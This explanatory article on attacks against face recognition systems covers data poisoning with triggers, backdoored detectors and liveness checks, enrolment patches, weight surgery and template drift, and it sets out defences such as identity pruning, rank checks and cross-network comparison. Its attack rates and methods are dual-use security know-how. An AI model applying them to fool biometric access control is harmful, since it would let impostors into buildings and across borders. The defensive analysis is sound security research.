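The attack still works almost perfectly at a poisoning rate of 0.0005, or one image in 2,000, but collapses at 0.0001. Le Roux and colleagues think the network forgets the trigger between one poisoned batch and the next. If so, the minimum rate depends on the batch size and training schedule, and might differ for a network trained by someone else. The success rate was slightly higher at 0.0005 than at 0.001, so chance differences between training runs evidently matter too.

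The MS1MV2 dataset has about 5.8 million images, so to poison one in 2,000 the attacker needs about 2,900 images, all with the same label. The average person in the dataset has fewer than 100, so a trainer who counted the images per person would notice. One proposed defence removes identities that a network learns suspiciously fast.

An attacker might avoid false labels by adding the trigger only to photos that show the target identity. How often this works depends heavily on the trigger. On MobileFaceNet, a patterned mask still worked every time, a faint wave pattern across the whole face worked 25% to 62% of the time, and the small corner patch worked at most 3.5% of the time. The network can already recognise the target by face, so training does little to make it rely on the patch.

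### Getting through the rest of the system

A trigger that fools the embedding network is useless if the liveness check rejects the person wearing it. Le Roux and colleagues tested 20 complete systems, made up of every combination of two face detectors, two liveness checks and five embedding networks. The test images showed 256 people, and the researchers added the triggers digitally before running face detection.

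Their measure is the survival rate:

survival rate = share of triggered faces detected × share of those judged live × share of the remaining pairs that match

For a wave pattern and a backdoored MobileFaceNet, the formula gives 94.2% × 79.4% × 95.3% = 71.3%. It counts detection and liveness only once, although the insider also has to pass both when enrolling, so the result is best read as the attacker's chance of success in one attempt after the insider has enrolled.

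The table gives survival rates for systems that use the same detector design and MobileFaceNet but different liveness checks. Only one network in each system has a backdoor.

| Network with the backdoor | Trigger | Survival with liveness check AENet | Survival with liveness check MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding network | Small patch | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| Embedding network | Wave pattern | 71.3% | 68.4% |
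| Liveness check | Glasses | 52.5% | 40.3% |
| Liveness check | Wave pattern | 82.5% | 79.9% |
| Detector, which finds a face where there is none | Wave pattern | 71.8% | 73.5% |
| Detector, which misplaces the eyes and mouth | Wave pattern | 93.4% | 0.9% |

The small patch fools the backdoored embedding network 98% of the time, but only about a fifth of attempts succeed because the liveness check, AENet, blocks the rest. AENet passed 96% of ordinary live faces but only 20.5% of live faces with the patch. (The paper labels the column with the 96% figure "false rejection rate", which is probably a mistake, since a check that rejected 96% of honest people would be useless.) Although AENet had no training against this trigger, it stopped most of the attacks because a coloured square on a face looks unnatural.

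The last row of the table has both the highest and the lowest rate. A detector marks the eyes, nose and mouth so that the software can turn the face upright. The backdoor makes it misplace these points by 30 degrees, so the later networks receive a tilted face unlike those they were trained on. AENet classified 97.6% of these faces as live, and the clean MobileFaceNet matched 98.3% of the remaining pairs, all of which showed two different people. MobileNetV2 passed only 1.6% of the tilted faces. One backdoored network can therefore be enough to compromise a system, as Le Roux and colleagues argue, but this depends on the other networks.

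Some of the success with the wave pattern does not depend much on backdoors. When only the liveness check was backdoored, the clean MobileFaceNet still matched 89.6% of pairs of different people who both had the wave across their faces. The backdoored MobileFaceNet matched 95.3%, though on live faces instead of fakes. A strong pattern over the whole face evidently makes this network match different people even without a backdoor. Another clean embedding network, IRSE50, matched only 21.0% of such pairs. With the small patch, the clean MobileFaceNet matched 2.9% of pairs and the backdoored one 97.8%, so the patch results are better evidence of what poisoning adds. The wave results suggest that an attack might need only a doctored enrolment, with no change to any network.

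Le Roux and colleagues also put a face quality check in front of the liveness check. It rejected few of the triggered faces, letting through 90% of those with the small patch and 70% of those with the wave. With the quality check in place, the survival rate for the patch was 51.3%, higher than without it. A filter can only remove faces, so some other difference between the two experiments must explain the increase.

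### A sticky note in front of a real camera

Digital triggers are always sharp, flat and in the right place. To test a physical trigger, the researchers poisoned a MobileFaceNet with pictures of a plain beige sticky note. They took 20 photographs of the note held in the hand at different angles and pasted the cut-outs onto training faces. The attack always worked in digital tests.

Le Roux and colleagues then photographed ten people holding a real note, in nine sessions over two days, and ran the pictures through a full system with a clean detector and liveness check. About 70% of pairs of pictures from the same day got through, compared with about 20% of pairs from different days. They attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting.

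The 20% is the more relevant figure, because an insider would normally enrol days or months before the attacker turns up. It is still high for a door. If the company allowed three attempts and the attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 49% chance of getting in. But three attempts on the same day would share the same light, so the real chance is probably lower. The estimates are also rough, because there were only about 50 pairs per day. Even if the pairs were independent, the 70% could be anything from about 56% to 81%.

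The trigger was also fragile. It failed when a hand covered two or more sides of the note, when someone had crossed it out or drawn a large circle on it, and when the holder squeezed it so that the light fell unevenly. The network seems to respond to clean edges around a large beige area. An attacker who knows this can hold the note properly, but a receptionist may be suspicious of a new employee who wants to be photographed with one.

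A backdoored detector did better in front of the camera. Le Roux and colleagues printed the pattern that makes the detector find a face where there is none, and used the same printout for enrolment and verification. More than 95% of attempts survived. The system had in effect enrolled the printout, so anyone who held it up could pass. The pattern that makes the detector misplace the eyes and mouth was less reliable, as the detector kept switching between the right and wrong positions. The researchers didn't calculate a survival rate for that pattern.

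## Corrupting the stored reference instead of the network

If the stored reference is false, the system gives the wrong answer and can let in the wrong person, even when the network's comparison is perfectly accurate.

One-shot systems are the most vulnerable because they have no second reference to check a false one against. Suppose an employee's genuine photos have a cosine similarity of 0.75 with one another, as in the earlier toy case, and one reference in the employee's record is false. The false reference has a similarity of 0.75 with an outsider's face, and the genuine photos have a similarity of 0 with both. The table shows the outsider's score at a door with a threshold of 0.45.

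| References in the record, one of them false | Score against their average | Score against the closest one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

With three references, averaging is already enough to reject the outsider. If the system uses the closest reference instead, the extra photos give no protection, because one false reference is enough to produce a match.

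### A pattern worn at enrolment and at the door

In the previous section, an insider enrolled while wearing a trigger that a backdoored network had learned. In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a printed pattern to make the same kind of attack work on networks without a backdoor. They had found that covering the eyes or nose makes different people's embeddings much more similar, while covering the mouth or cheeks has less effect. Their pattern therefore covers the eye region and replaces the features that networks rely on most.

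To find out how much the false enrolment contributes, they also tested a pattern worn only at the door, with an ordinary photo of the insider as the reference. On networks other than the one used to design the patterns, this succeeded between 0.2% and 85% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% when the pattern was in both images. The difference makes sense, because a pattern worn only at the door has to make every wearer resemble one particular person, whereas an enrolled pattern only has to match its copy in the reference photo. A stricter threshold doesn't help much, since most networks still accepted nearly all wearers at a cosine threshold close to 0.7.

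Chen and colleagues then printed the patterns and tried all 25 combinations of five insiders and five impostors in front of a camera. Of five commercial face recognition services, ArcSoft and Face++ each accepted 96% of the combinations, Alibaba 56%, Tencent 32% and Huawei 8%. Three access-control devices with liveness checks accepted 13, 25 and 5 of the 25, with up to three tries each. (The paper gives 13 out of 25 as 42%, but it is 52%.) The samples are so small that 5 out of 25 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 41%, even if the combinations were independent.

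When the impostors also wore face masks, all three devices accepted every combination. Chen and colleagues explain that the mask hides the rest of the face, leaving the network little besides the pattern to compare. But the results don't include masked strangers without the pattern, so the masks alone may have caused some of the matches.

Le Roux and colleagues retested the attack on complete systems with clean networks. In four systems that shared a face detector and a liveness check (AENet), the embedding networks matched 90% to 97% of pairs of different people wearing the pattern, but AENet passed only about 25% of the wearers' faces, so the overall survival rate was 22% to 24%. The small patch used with a backdoored MobileFaceNet had a survival rate of 20% in the same kind of system. An attacker with an insider may therefore gain little by also planting that backdoor, although the pattern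 for clean networks is larger and more conspicuous.

Retraining the network has not yet solved the problem. Chen and colleagues tried to train a network to tell faces apart even when they all carry the same disturbance. The similarity between wearers fell at first, but then accuracy on ordinary faces collapsed and the similarity rose again.

### A pattern worn only at enrolment

A guard or a liveness check may notice an impostor's disguise. An attacker can avoid the need for one by enrolling a template that lies between several people's embeddings, so that all of them match it with bare faces. One way is morphing, which blends photos of two or more people into one image for enrolment. *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition* (2021) proposes enrolling a slightly altered photo of a real person that also matches people who never enrolled.

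In *UniID*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) corrupt the stored reference with a printed patch that the insider wears once, while enrolling. In a first trial, they picked an insider and ten accomplices at random from LFW and digitally placed a 25-by-25-pixel patch on the insider's cheek. They computed a new patch for every possible group of accomplices.

| Accomplices who must all pass | Groups for which the attack worked |
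|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | 10 of 45 |
| 3 | 4 of 120 |
| 4 to 10 | 0 of 848 |

The fall is steeper than geometry alone can explain. If the template could lie exactly midway between k people whose cones are perpendicular, with each photo 30° from the centre of its cone, each person's photo would have a cosine of 0.866/√k with the template. At the network's default threshold of 0.24, the template could then match up to 13 people. The limit seems to come from the patch, which can't move the embedding to every position the attacker might want.

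The attack is much stronger when the accomplices are chosen to suit the insider's face. Wu and colleagues report success rates with two chosen accomplices of up to 100% when they knew the network and up to 79% when they didn't. They also extended the attack to more than eight people.

A strict threshold is a better defense here than against a pattern that everyone wears. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the patch raised one accomplice's score from 0.20 to 0.43 and another's from 0.18 to 0.31. Both pass at a threshold of 0.24, but neither would pass at 0.45. The insider's own scores fell by only about 0.1, so the insider could keep using the door and nobody would have a reason to look at the template.

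### A template that drifts

Some systems update their templates as people's faces change. Apple's Face ID, for example, can add a new image after a successful match, or after a failed one if the user promptly enters the passcode. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes how an attacker could exploit such updates without being present at enrolment.

The attacker needs access to the phone's camera, one photo of the owner and, for the strongest version of the attack, knowledge of the network. They wear a series of coloured glasses, each computed to place their embedding just inside the region the system accepts. Each accepted image becomes part of the template and shifts that region a little towards the attacker's real face, until the system accepts them without glasses.

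The number of steps depends heavily on how many images the owner enrolled. Suppose the attacker's embedding is 90° from the owner's, the system accepts anything within 63° of the average, and the attacker can always place an image 60° from that average. If the owner enrolled one image, the first false image moves the average by 30°, which leaves the attacker's bare face 60° away, close enough to pass. If the owner enrolled ten identical images, the first false image moves the average by less than 5°, and the attacker needs seven false images before their bare face passes.

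Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack on 1,000 attacker-victim pairs, with ten enrolled images per victim. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the photos of the attacker without glasses. The table gives the results for FaceNet, including attempts in which the system rejected the glasses.

| What the system compares a new face with | Success after 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
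|---|---|---|---|
| The average of all stored images | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| An average that gives recent images more weight | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| The closest stored image | 40% | 93% | 95% |

The owner would probably notice nothing, because the system kept the old images and accepted the owner almost as often as before. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, the system discarded old images as it added new ones. After ten false images, it rejected the owner more than 90% of the time, which would prompt most people to enrol again and so remove the attacker.

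These figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The glasses were digital edits to photos, and a printed pair in front of a real camera would give less control over the embedding. The attacker also knew the network. When Lovisotto and colleagues designed the glasses on a different network, the success rate after ten attempts was only 5% to 30%, mostly because the system never accepted the glasses.

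One proposed detector uses the direction of the template updates. For each new image, it computes the vector from the centre of the owner's template to the image's embedding, then the cosine between that vector and the previous image's. An attacker's images all lead towards the same face, so these cosines are high. The owner's images usually scatter in different directions.

Some legitimate changes in appearance also have a consistent direction. The detector's equal error rate on FaceNet was between 6% and 8% for changes in age, pose and facial hair, but 14% for glasses, especially sunglasses. At the equal-error threshold for all these changes combined, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second false image. By then, a system that used the average accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's bare-faced photos.

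But the detector needs two updates to make a comparison, so it can't stop the 40% of attacks that succeed on the first attempt against a system that uses the closest image, or an attack on the toy system with a single enrolled image. In the tests, the false images also directly followed one another. If the owner unlocks the phone between the attacker's visits, the owner's images break up the sequence, and a detector that compares only neighbouring updates might miss the pattern.

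### People who alter their own photos

A false reference can also protect the person it shows. Some companies collect photos from the web and build galleries that police or private customers can search. Fawkes, a free tool released in July 2020, lets people make small changes to their photos before posting them. It uses a known face network to compute changes that move the photos' embeddings away from those of the person's unaltered photos. A company that collects the altered photos stores false references, so a search using an ordinary security camera photo should fail to find the right person.

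*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, the researchers altered all of one celebrity's "published" photos, then searched the gallery with unaltered ones. The tools worked fairly well against WebFace, an older network. The search returned the wrong name 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people whose photos hadn't been altered.

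The protection didn't last. The April 2021 update of Fawkes caused errors in every search with the network it was designed against, but it failed against MagFace, published a month earlier. LowKey still worked against MagFace but failed against a version of OpenAI's CLIP that the researchers had retrained on faces.

A company that doesn't want to wait for a better network can run the public tool on other people's photos and train its own network to ignore the changes. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this, the error rate for people with altered photos was no higher than for anyone else. They also trained a detector that found altered photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so using the tool could draw attention to the person it was meant to protect.

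Their main argument is that a person has to choose the alteration before posting a photo and can't change it once a company has copied the photo, while the company chooses its network afterwards and can keep choosing new ones for years. The altered photo therefore has to fool every future network, since the company needs only one that isn't fooled. Updating the tool doesn't restore the protection of old photos. The updated version of Fawkes had completely beaten one network, but when half of a person's photos carried the original changes and half the updated ones, that network's error rate was only 6%.

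A single unaltered photo can also undo most of the protection, because these searches return the person with the closest reference. Most people had unaltered photos online before these tools existed. Matching to the closest reference is also why a single false one can admit an impostor.

The experiments measured only whether the right person ranked first, and they applied no threshold. An automatic system with a strict threshold might miss more of the altered photos, while an investigator who looks through the top 50 candidates would miss fewer.

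Newer tools have improved more on appearance than on this timing problem. *AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that people downloaded Fawkes nearly a million times but that few regularly use such tools, partly because the changes look like flaws. Its 40 filters imitate popular Instagram filters, so the changes are meant to be visible. Participants in a 630-person study found these filters much more acceptable than the earlier tools, and the filters worked at least as well against open-source networks. The paper describes the aim of such methods as evading, obstructing or buying time, not necessarily permanent protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation instead.

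### Enrolment conditions that stop these attacks

No single enrolment rule stops all four attacks. The entries below follow from what each one requires. Chen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues assumed that nobody would stop the insider, so their experiments don't measure how many disguises a trained clerk would catch.

| Attack | Supervised capture with a bare face | Several references | Frozen template |
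|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern worn at enrolment and at the door | Stops it | Help if most are genuine and the system averages them | Keeps the false reference in place |
| Pattern worn only at enrolment | Stops it | Help under the same conditions | Keeps the false reference in place |
| Drift through updates | Doesn't stop it, because the attack comes later | Slow it down if the system averages them | Stops it |
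| Photos altered by their owner | Stops it, but a company copying photos from the web can't arrange it | One unaltered photo can undo it | Preserves the protection if the company has deleted the photos |

Supervised capture is probably the most useful rule for the company with 2,000 employees. A member of staff takes the photo, asks the employee to remove anything that covers the face, and doesn't accept uploaded files, because a clerk can see a patch on someone's cheek but may miss a subtle change to a digital image. But Chen and colleagues, drawing on a user survey by Wu and colleagues, report that staff rarely supervise people while they enrol. Wu and colleagues also name two makers of access-control devices, Hikvision and Invixium, whose products let users upload their own photos.

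Storing several references helps only if the insider can't falsify them all. Five photos taken in one session with the same patch are no better than one. Photos taken on different days by different staff would force the insider to repeat the deception each time.

Freezing the template prevents drift, but the reference becomes more outdated each year. A compromise is to require separate proof of identity before each update. Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system, requires the PIN or password first, which stops a stranger with the phone or laptop but not a relative who knows the PIN. The company could instead take a new supervised photo every few years. It should also supervise any replacement photo an employee requests, since an insider could otherwise swap a genuine first photo for a false one later.

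## Checking a model and defending a deployed system

Supervised enrolment keeps false references out of the gallery, but it can't reveal a backdoor in the network. An operator can look for one before installing the network and while the system is running, and also during training if they have any control over it.

### Hashes and the origin of the file

The easiest check is to compare hashes. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file, and changing even one weight produces a completely different string. If the company with 2,000 employees downloads FaceNet and the file's hash matches the one the publisher lists, the company has the publisher's file. It should get the published hash from somewhere other than the download site, because an attacker who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too.

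A matching hash rules out only changes made after the hash was published. If a dishonest trainer or poisoned data put a backdoor into the network before then, the backdoored file will still match.

Khan and colleagues explain why hashes are also a weak defence against weight surgery, the attack that edits the last layer to hide one person or merge two. The attacker presents the edited network as a fine-tuned version of a public one, so everyone expects its hash to differ from the original's, and there is no earlier hash of the fine-tuned version to compare it with. An attacker who breaks into a running system can wait for a software update, when the hash changes anyway. Even when a hash exposes a change, it doesn't show whom the attacker targeted.

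The company can still narrow down where a backdoor could be. Retraining only the last layer leaves the other layers unchanged, so the company can download the original network and compare the two files layer by layer. In FaceNet, the last layer holds about 4% of the weights, and if the other 96% are identical in both files, anything the uploader added is in the last layer. The company can then test both versions on its own photos. If the fine-tuned version makes no fewer errors than the original, the company has no reason to use it.

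These comparisons have to cover the version that will run. Operators often shrink a network before installing it, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, study backdoors that such a conversion activates and derive compression thresholds for them. A network with such a backdoor could pass every test before conversion and misbehave only on the device at the door. The company should therefore do the conversion itself, repeat its accuracy tests on the converted network and record that file's hash for later comparison.

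### The rank of the last layer

Weight surgery in its simple form leaves a trace because it lowers the rank of the weight matrix by one. The rank is the number of independent directions the matrix's outputs can take, and the surgery removes one of them.

Suppose a last layer turns three features into two numbers, using the weights (1, 0, 2) for the first and (0, 1, 1) for the second. An attacker who removes the direction (0.6, 0.8) changes them to

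(0.64, −0.48, 0.80) and (−0.48, 0.36, −0.60)

Each weight in the second row is −0.75 times the one above it, so the two outputs always have the same ratio and the rank has fallen from two to one. This is easy to miss at first sight because none of the weights is zero.

FaceNet's last layer has 512 rows of 1,792 weights. Training is noisy enough that no row is likely to be an exact linear combination of the others, so Zehavi and colleagues expect an untouched layer to have the full rank of 512. Each shattered person or merged pair lowers the rank by one, so the last layer of the network in which they hid ten celebrities should have a rank of 502.

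The singular value decomposition of the matrix gives 512 numbers that measure how strongly the layer passes on each independent direction. A removed direction has a value of zero, or close to zero because of rounding. Zehavi and colleagues found that the other values hardly change, so the tester has to look at the smallest ones.

A low rank doesn't prove that anyone attacked the network, since a developer might have compressed the layer to save space. Some networks that nobody has attacked may also have very small singular values, since Bowditch and colleagues found that the embeddings of several leading systems lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace. A full rank doesn't rule out an attack either, because Zehavi and colleagues also showed a variant of their attack that passes the rank check.

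If the original network is available, the company can learn more by subtracting its last-layer weights from those of the deployed network. Simple weight surgery changes the weights along only one direction of the embedding space, or two if the attacker also stretches it, so the difference has a rank of one or two. Ordinary retraining usually changes all 917,504 weights in many independent ways, which gives the difference a higher rank. This contrast follows from the algebra of the attack, not from an experiment. It also has exceptions, because some legitimate fine-tuning methods make low-rank changes by design, and other edits to the layer could mask the pattern.

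Unnervik proposes a check that might work when there is no original network to compare with. The operator studies how the weights of clean networks are distributed and flags an unknown network whose weights don't fit that distribution. This requires a collection of networks of the same design that are known to be clean, which few operators have.

### Error rates for each person

Shattering one person's identity in the model barely changes the average false non-match rate (FNMR), but almost every comparison between that person's own photos fails. The company can therefore look for the attack by computing the FNMR separately for each employee.

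Suppose a company has two photos of each of its 2,000 employees. At a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1%, about 20 honest employees will fail to match themselves, and any employee an attacker has hidden will probably fail too. The company then takes five new photos of each person who failed, about 100 photos, and compares all ten pairs for each person. An employee whose old photo was bad will match in nearly all ten pairs. Zehavi and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 97.41%, so a hidden employee will usually fail in nine or ten pairs, and has about a 2.6% chance of matching in the first round and escaping the second check.

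Some honest people may also keep failing verification because the network handles their faces badly. Running the same photos through another developer's network would help show whether the photos or the first network is at fault. If the second network matches the photos easily, the fault is probably in the first, and the company needs to replace it whether or not anyone tampered with it.

Looking for merged employees means comparing every employee with every other, which makes 1,999,000 pairs. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, about 200 of those pairs will match falsely. A reviewer who handles ten cases an hour needs 20 hours to check them.

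Most of these matches will have innocent explanations. Grother lists the usual causes of high scores between records of supposedly different people: one person enrolled under two identities, twins, and siblings. Twins and other multiples made up 3.2% of US births in 2022. A merged pair may stand out because the two people look nothing alike, but an attacker can also merge two people who look similar.

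This check works only for people whose photos are in the test. That excludes impostors from outside the company, and a border agency can't test every future traveller. Police with a watchlist are in a better position because the people with the strongest motive to disappear from the station's cameras are on the list, and police often hold several photos of them. Testing all 500 people on a list would take very little computing time, though the police would have to repeat the test for each new name and each new version of the network.

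### Defences during training

An organisation that trains its own network can try to prevent poisoned images from affecting the network. The attack it needs to stop uses training images in which many different people wear the same trigger and share one false label.

Le Roux and colleagues noticed that when they trained a network from scratch, it usually learned to match the triggered faces sooner than it learned to recognise honest people. They suggest that a simple trigger is easier to learn than the fine details of a face. Their defence, early identity pruning, turns this into a rule:

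1. Record how often the network correctly classifies each identity in the training data.
2. After 500 batches of images, remove the identity with the highest accuracy.
3. Reset the records and repeat every 500 batches, until ten identities are gone.

(The printed algorithm selects the lowest accuracy in one line, but the text and the algorithm's own comment make clear that it should be the highest.)

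The attack success rate fell to zero by batch 3,000 on all five network designs tested. With batches of 1,024 images, the whole procedure ends after 5.1 million images, less than one pass through the MS1MV2 dataset. It loses up to nine honest identities out of thousands, and the finished networks were about as accurate as normally trained ones.

Le Roux and colleagues also recommend using large datasets with many identities and limiting the number of images per identity, because they had found that poisoning one image in 2,000 worked almost perfectly, while poisoning one in 10,000 failed. MS1MV2 has 5.8 million images, so one in 10,000 is 580 images. A limit of 500 per identity would keep any single false label below that share and discard little data, because the average person in the dataset has fewer than 100 images.

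The same limit is harder to apply to a small dataset. CASIA-WebFace has almost 500,000 images of more than 10,000 people, so a limit of one in 10,000 is only 50 images, roughly the average number for an honest person. To enforce it, the organisation would have to throw away a large part of its data.

Both defences assume that the poisoned images share a label. But triggered faces also matched one another when Le Roux and colleagues gave the poisoned images random labels. Random labels spread those images across many identities, so removing ten identities or limiting the number of images in each may not help. That experiment poisoned far more images than the minimum, and Le Roux and colleagues don't report testing their defence against it.

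Neither measure affects an attacker who edits the weights after training. An operator who buys a finished network can't apply them either, and can only ask what the vendor did.

### Comparing the last layer with an earlier one

Weight surgery changes only the last layer. When a passport gate compares the faces of two people whose identities have been merged, the earlier layers still process the faces as different, and only the last layer brings them together. Khan and colleagues built a detector that checks for this disagreement between layers in every pair the system compares.

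The detector measures the cosine distance between the two images twice, once from the final embeddings and once from the outputs of the last nonlinear layer before them. In FaceNet, that earlier layer alone separates mated from non-mated pairs with 99% accuracy. The two distances aren't directly comparable, so the operator takes 64 mated and 64 non-mated image pairs of people the attack doesn't target and fits a bell curve to each group at each layer. The possibly altered network can supply all four curves, so the operator doesn't need a clean copy.

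For a new pair, the detector reads off the height of both curves at the measured distance and computes, for each layer,

score = height of non-mated curve ÷ (height of mated curve + height of non-mated curve)

A score near 0 means the pair looks mated at that layer, and a score near 1 means it looks non-mated. The detector raises an alarm if the two layers' scores differ by more than a set limit.

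Suppose mated pairs have an average distance of 0.3 at both layers, while non-mated pairs average 0.6 at the earlier layer and 0.9 at the last. All four distributions have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the limit is 0.8.

| Pair | Earlier distance | Earlier score | Last distance | Last score | Difference | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest traveller | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.05 | No |
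| Two merged people who look different | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Two merged look-alikes | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.65 | No |
| Shattered man, photos far apart | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Shattered man, photos just too far apart to match | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 | No |

Khan and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 FaceNets with one merged pair each and 1,000 with four shattered people each. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that 0.1% of honest pairs caused an alarm, it caught 95.6% of merged pairs and 92.0% of shattered pairs. At 0.01%, it still caught 92.5% of merged pairs. At 0.0016%, the strictest setting, it caught 88.9% of merged pairs and 82.1% of shattered pairs.

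The two misses in the example match weaknesses that Khan and colleagues describe. Merging is harder to detect when the people look alike, because the earlier layer gives only weak evidence that they are different people. Shattering is harder to detect than merging because it scatters a person's photos unevenly, and some pairs end up only slightly too far apart.

The detector also gets worse as one network holds more targets. But adding targets also lowers the network's accuracy on other people, more after merging than after shattering, so an ordinary accuracy test may expose the attack.

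More fundamentally, the detector depends on the earlier layers being sound. It offers little protection against a backdoor trained into the whole network, because both layers may then give the same wrong answer. All the tests used one network design and LFW photos. The work is at an early stage. The paper, prepared for a workshop in April 2026, is labelled an unpublished working draft, and SoS-VO's listing for the workshop talk, *Work-in-Progress*, describes it the same way.

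Running the detector adds almost no computation at a passport gate, which processes both images anyway. But the company's stored templates for its door contain only final embeddings, so the company would have to run all its enrolment photos through the network again and also store the earlier layer's output, which takes several kilobytes per image.

An operator who distrusts the last layer can also skip it and compare the earlier layer's outputs directly. This would raise the error rate on balanced pairs to about 1%, from the 0.2% that Khan and colleagues measured for the full network. A better long-term solution is to train a new last layer from random weights on trusted photos, which removes any backdoor that is only in the old layer.

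### Most alarms will be false

The detector has the same problem as the station's watchlist, because attacks are rare. Suppose an airport's gates compare 100,000 pairs of images, and one pair comes from a traveller using someone else's passport with a merged photo.

- The 99,999 honest pairs cause 99,999 × 0.1% ≈ 100 false alarms.
- The attacked pair causes 0.956 true alarms on average.

Only about one alarm in 100 is therefore real. At the false positive rate of 0.0016%, there would be 1.6 false alarms and 0.889 true ones, so more than a third of the alarms would be real. But if only one pair in 10 million is an attack, even that rate gives about 180 false alarms for each true one.

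The strict setting is also hard to calibrate, because the airport needs roughly 6 million honest pairs from its own cameras to measure a rate of 1.6 in 100,000 to within about 20%. A limit chosen on LFW photos could produce many more alarms on blurred or badly lit photos.

A hundred alarms a day can still be manageable if an officer can resolve each one in a moment by comparing the traveller with the passport photo. The officer will often notice if the two people look quite different, but is least reliable with look-alikes, whom the detector is also more likely to miss.

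The company can also sort its alarms by person, because the same employees return every day. With 2,000 entries a day, it can expect about two false alarms, mostly caused by bad pictures. Over 250 working days a year, each honest employee will set off one alarm every four years on average, whereas a shattered employee will set one off almost every morning. A log would make that obvious within a week. The log won't help against an impostor who comes only once.

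### Comparing two networks

If an attacker might have altered the earlier layers too, the operator needs a check that doesn't rely on that network alone. Unnervik and colleagues run every image through two independently sourced networks and check whether the embeddings agree.

Separately trained networks give the same face different embeddings, so Unnervik and colleagues train a translator, a single linear layer that converts one network's embeddings into the other's space. Training it takes about 13,000 face photos without names and a few seconds on an ordinary graphics card. The agreement score is the cosine similarity between the translated embedding and the second network's own embedding. If a trigger makes one network output the victim's embedding while the other still outputs the impostor's, the score should be low.

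They tested this with InsightFace, an off-the-shelf network, and with FaceNets they had trained themselves. Each backdoor made one person match one victim when a checkerboard or a small square appeared on the face. They kept only the backdoored networks that scored at least 80% on each of four measures, including attack success, which left 23 with the checkerboard and six with the square.

The table shows what happens as the operator accepts more false alarms on ordinary photos. The middle column gives the average, with the range in brackets, for ten combinations of networks and triggers in which at least one network had a backdoor. The last column gives the range for four combinations of clean networks.

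| Ordinary photos that cause an alarm | Triggered photos missed, with a backdoor | Triggered photos that cause an alarm, without any backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 59% (14–91%) | 0% |
| 1% | 22% (0.6–49%) | 0–4% |
| 5% | 4% (0–13%) | 13–31% |

None of the settings in the table would suit a busy airport. With 100,000 travellers a day, the last setting would produce 5,000 alarms on ordinary photos, while the first would miss more than half of the attacks. At the company's door, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 20 alarms a day, which a receptionist could perhaps handle.

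Unnervik and colleagues expect better results against more effective backdoors, because an embedding that lands exactly on the victim's matches the other network's output less well. They couldn't confirm this with the backdoors they had. Their FaceNets were also only about 84% accurate on their training identities, so the figures may not carry over to a good commercial network.

Le Roux and colleagues write that the method needs at least one network known to be benign, but Unnervik and colleagues reject this assumption, and their results support them. When each network had a different backdoor, the 1% setting missed 31% of photos with the checkerboard and 12% of those with the square, which is within the range for the other combinations. A trusted network is needed only to work out which of the two has a backdoor.

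These experiments didn't include backdoors without triggers, but the geometry suggests that it would matter a great deal which network's embeddings are translated. Suppose one network has had weight surgery, the other is clean, and translation between them would otherwise be perfect. A translator from the altered network to the clean one can't restore the direction that the attacker removed. For a typical uninvolved person, the translated embedding would still have a cosine of 0.999 with the clean network's own embedding. For the shattered man in the earlier toy case, the cosine would be only 0.5, and for a merged traveller about 0.79.

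When the translation runs the other way, the translator learns to imitate the altered network's embeddings, so it learns to remove the same direction that the weight surgery removed. The two embeddings of the shattered man would then agree, and the check would not detect the surgery. An operator worried about weight surgery should therefore translate from each network to the other. Unnervik and colleagues mention translating both ways at once as a possible extension.

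Without any translation, the operator can let each network compare the two images and then combine their decisions. A passport gate could open only if both networks find a match, so an impostor would need a merge in both. If each network wrongly rejects 1% of honest travellers, the pair rejects between 1% and 2%. A watchlist camera should instead raise an alarm if either network finds a match. A wanted man would then have to be shattered in both networks to avoid detection, but the camera could raise up to twice as many false alarms as it would with one network.

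All these arrangements depend on the networks being independent. Two networks from different companies may have been trained on the same public dataset, and poisoned images in that dataset could give both the same backdoor.

### Why searching for triggers isn't enough

Most published defences against backdoors look for a trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang et al., 2019) tries to reconstruct one by searching for a small pattern that makes a classifier give every image the same label. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) proposes testing common accessories, such as wigs, hats, beards and sunglasses, to find any that activate a backdoor.

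Other defences inspect the images. Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, use a majority vote among five vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, to decide whether a face image contains a trigger. If it does, the software adds calculated noise to cancel the trigger's effect. The paper reports 100% accuracy in detecting and correcting poisoned images on three datasets, including images with subtle triggers such as make-up.

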